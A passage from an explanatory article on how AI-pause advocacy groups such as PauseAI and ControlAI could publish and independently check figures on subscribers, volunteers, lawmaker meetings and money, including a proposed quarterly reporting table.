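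Opponents could also use the figures. García Martínez notes that technology companies and investors were mobilising up to $200 million through two political funds before the 2026 US midterm elections. Such funds could use a breakdown of supporters by district to identify lawmakers who face little pressure from those supporters. That is a good reason to keep district figures private, but a weak reason to withhold national totals. Publishing a small total may embarrass a group, but exaggerating it would let opponents discredit the group's other claims.

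Publishing a figure can also distort the work it measures. ControlAI, for example, could raise its conversion rate by meeting only politicians it expected to agree.

PauseAI Global's leaders say they are setting up a professional contact database that will log approaches and the responses to them. They say it will allow them to track valuable metrics, but they don't specify which ones or whether they will publish any. The database could supply some of the missing figures, such as how many approaches led to a reply and how many replies led to a meeting. PauseAI Australia already has volunteers compare the responses to their emails, although one of its founders says the group is still working out how to track which activities are effective.

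A shared database could hold supporters' names and notes on private conversations with politicians from more than 15 countries, so a single leak could do much more damage than a leak of scattered chat messages. The work also depends on money. In mid-2026 PauseAI Global expected its funds to last until October, and a donation was then expected to add about two months.

### A reporting standard for a small group

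A group with one paid organiser could publish a single page every three months, using the same closing date for every figure. The last column gives the nearest figure that any of the groups has already published.

| Figure | What to count | Nearest existing figure |
|---|---|---|
| List subscribers | All addresses, and those that clicked a link or replied in the past 90 days | ControlAI's total of more than 200,000 |
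| People who contacted a lawmaker | Different people in the quarter, and the number of offices they contacted | ControlAI's 30,000 people over fourteen months |
| Active volunteers | People who gave at least three hours in each of the three months | PauseAI UK's estimate of about 20 |
| Retention | Share of those who joined six months earlier and are still active | None |
| Chapters | Groups in which at least three people held a meeting or event in the quarter | The 12 national groups in PauseAI's coordinated campaign |
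| Lawmakers | How many the group approached and met, and how many signed with and without a meeting | ControlAI's named list and conversion rate |
| Money | Income, spending and paid staff | PauseAI US's tax return |

The group should mark estimates as estimates and leave earlier reports online. If it changes a definition, it should give that quarter's figure under both the old and new definitions, so readers can tell growth from a change in counting. If it can't fill in a row, it should write "not measured".

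Someone without ties to the group, such as the treasurer of an unrelated charity, could then check the page in an afternoon. The checker would compare the totals with the mailing software and the volunteer records, then phone 20 randomly chosen volunteers to ask whether they had given the hours claimed. The report would name the checker and describe the checks, but not name any volunteers. A sample of 20 from a long list would almost certainly include a false entry if a quarter of the entries were false, but would miss them all about a third of the time if only one in twenty were. A group of PauseAI UK's size has only about 20 such volunteers, so the checker could phone them all.
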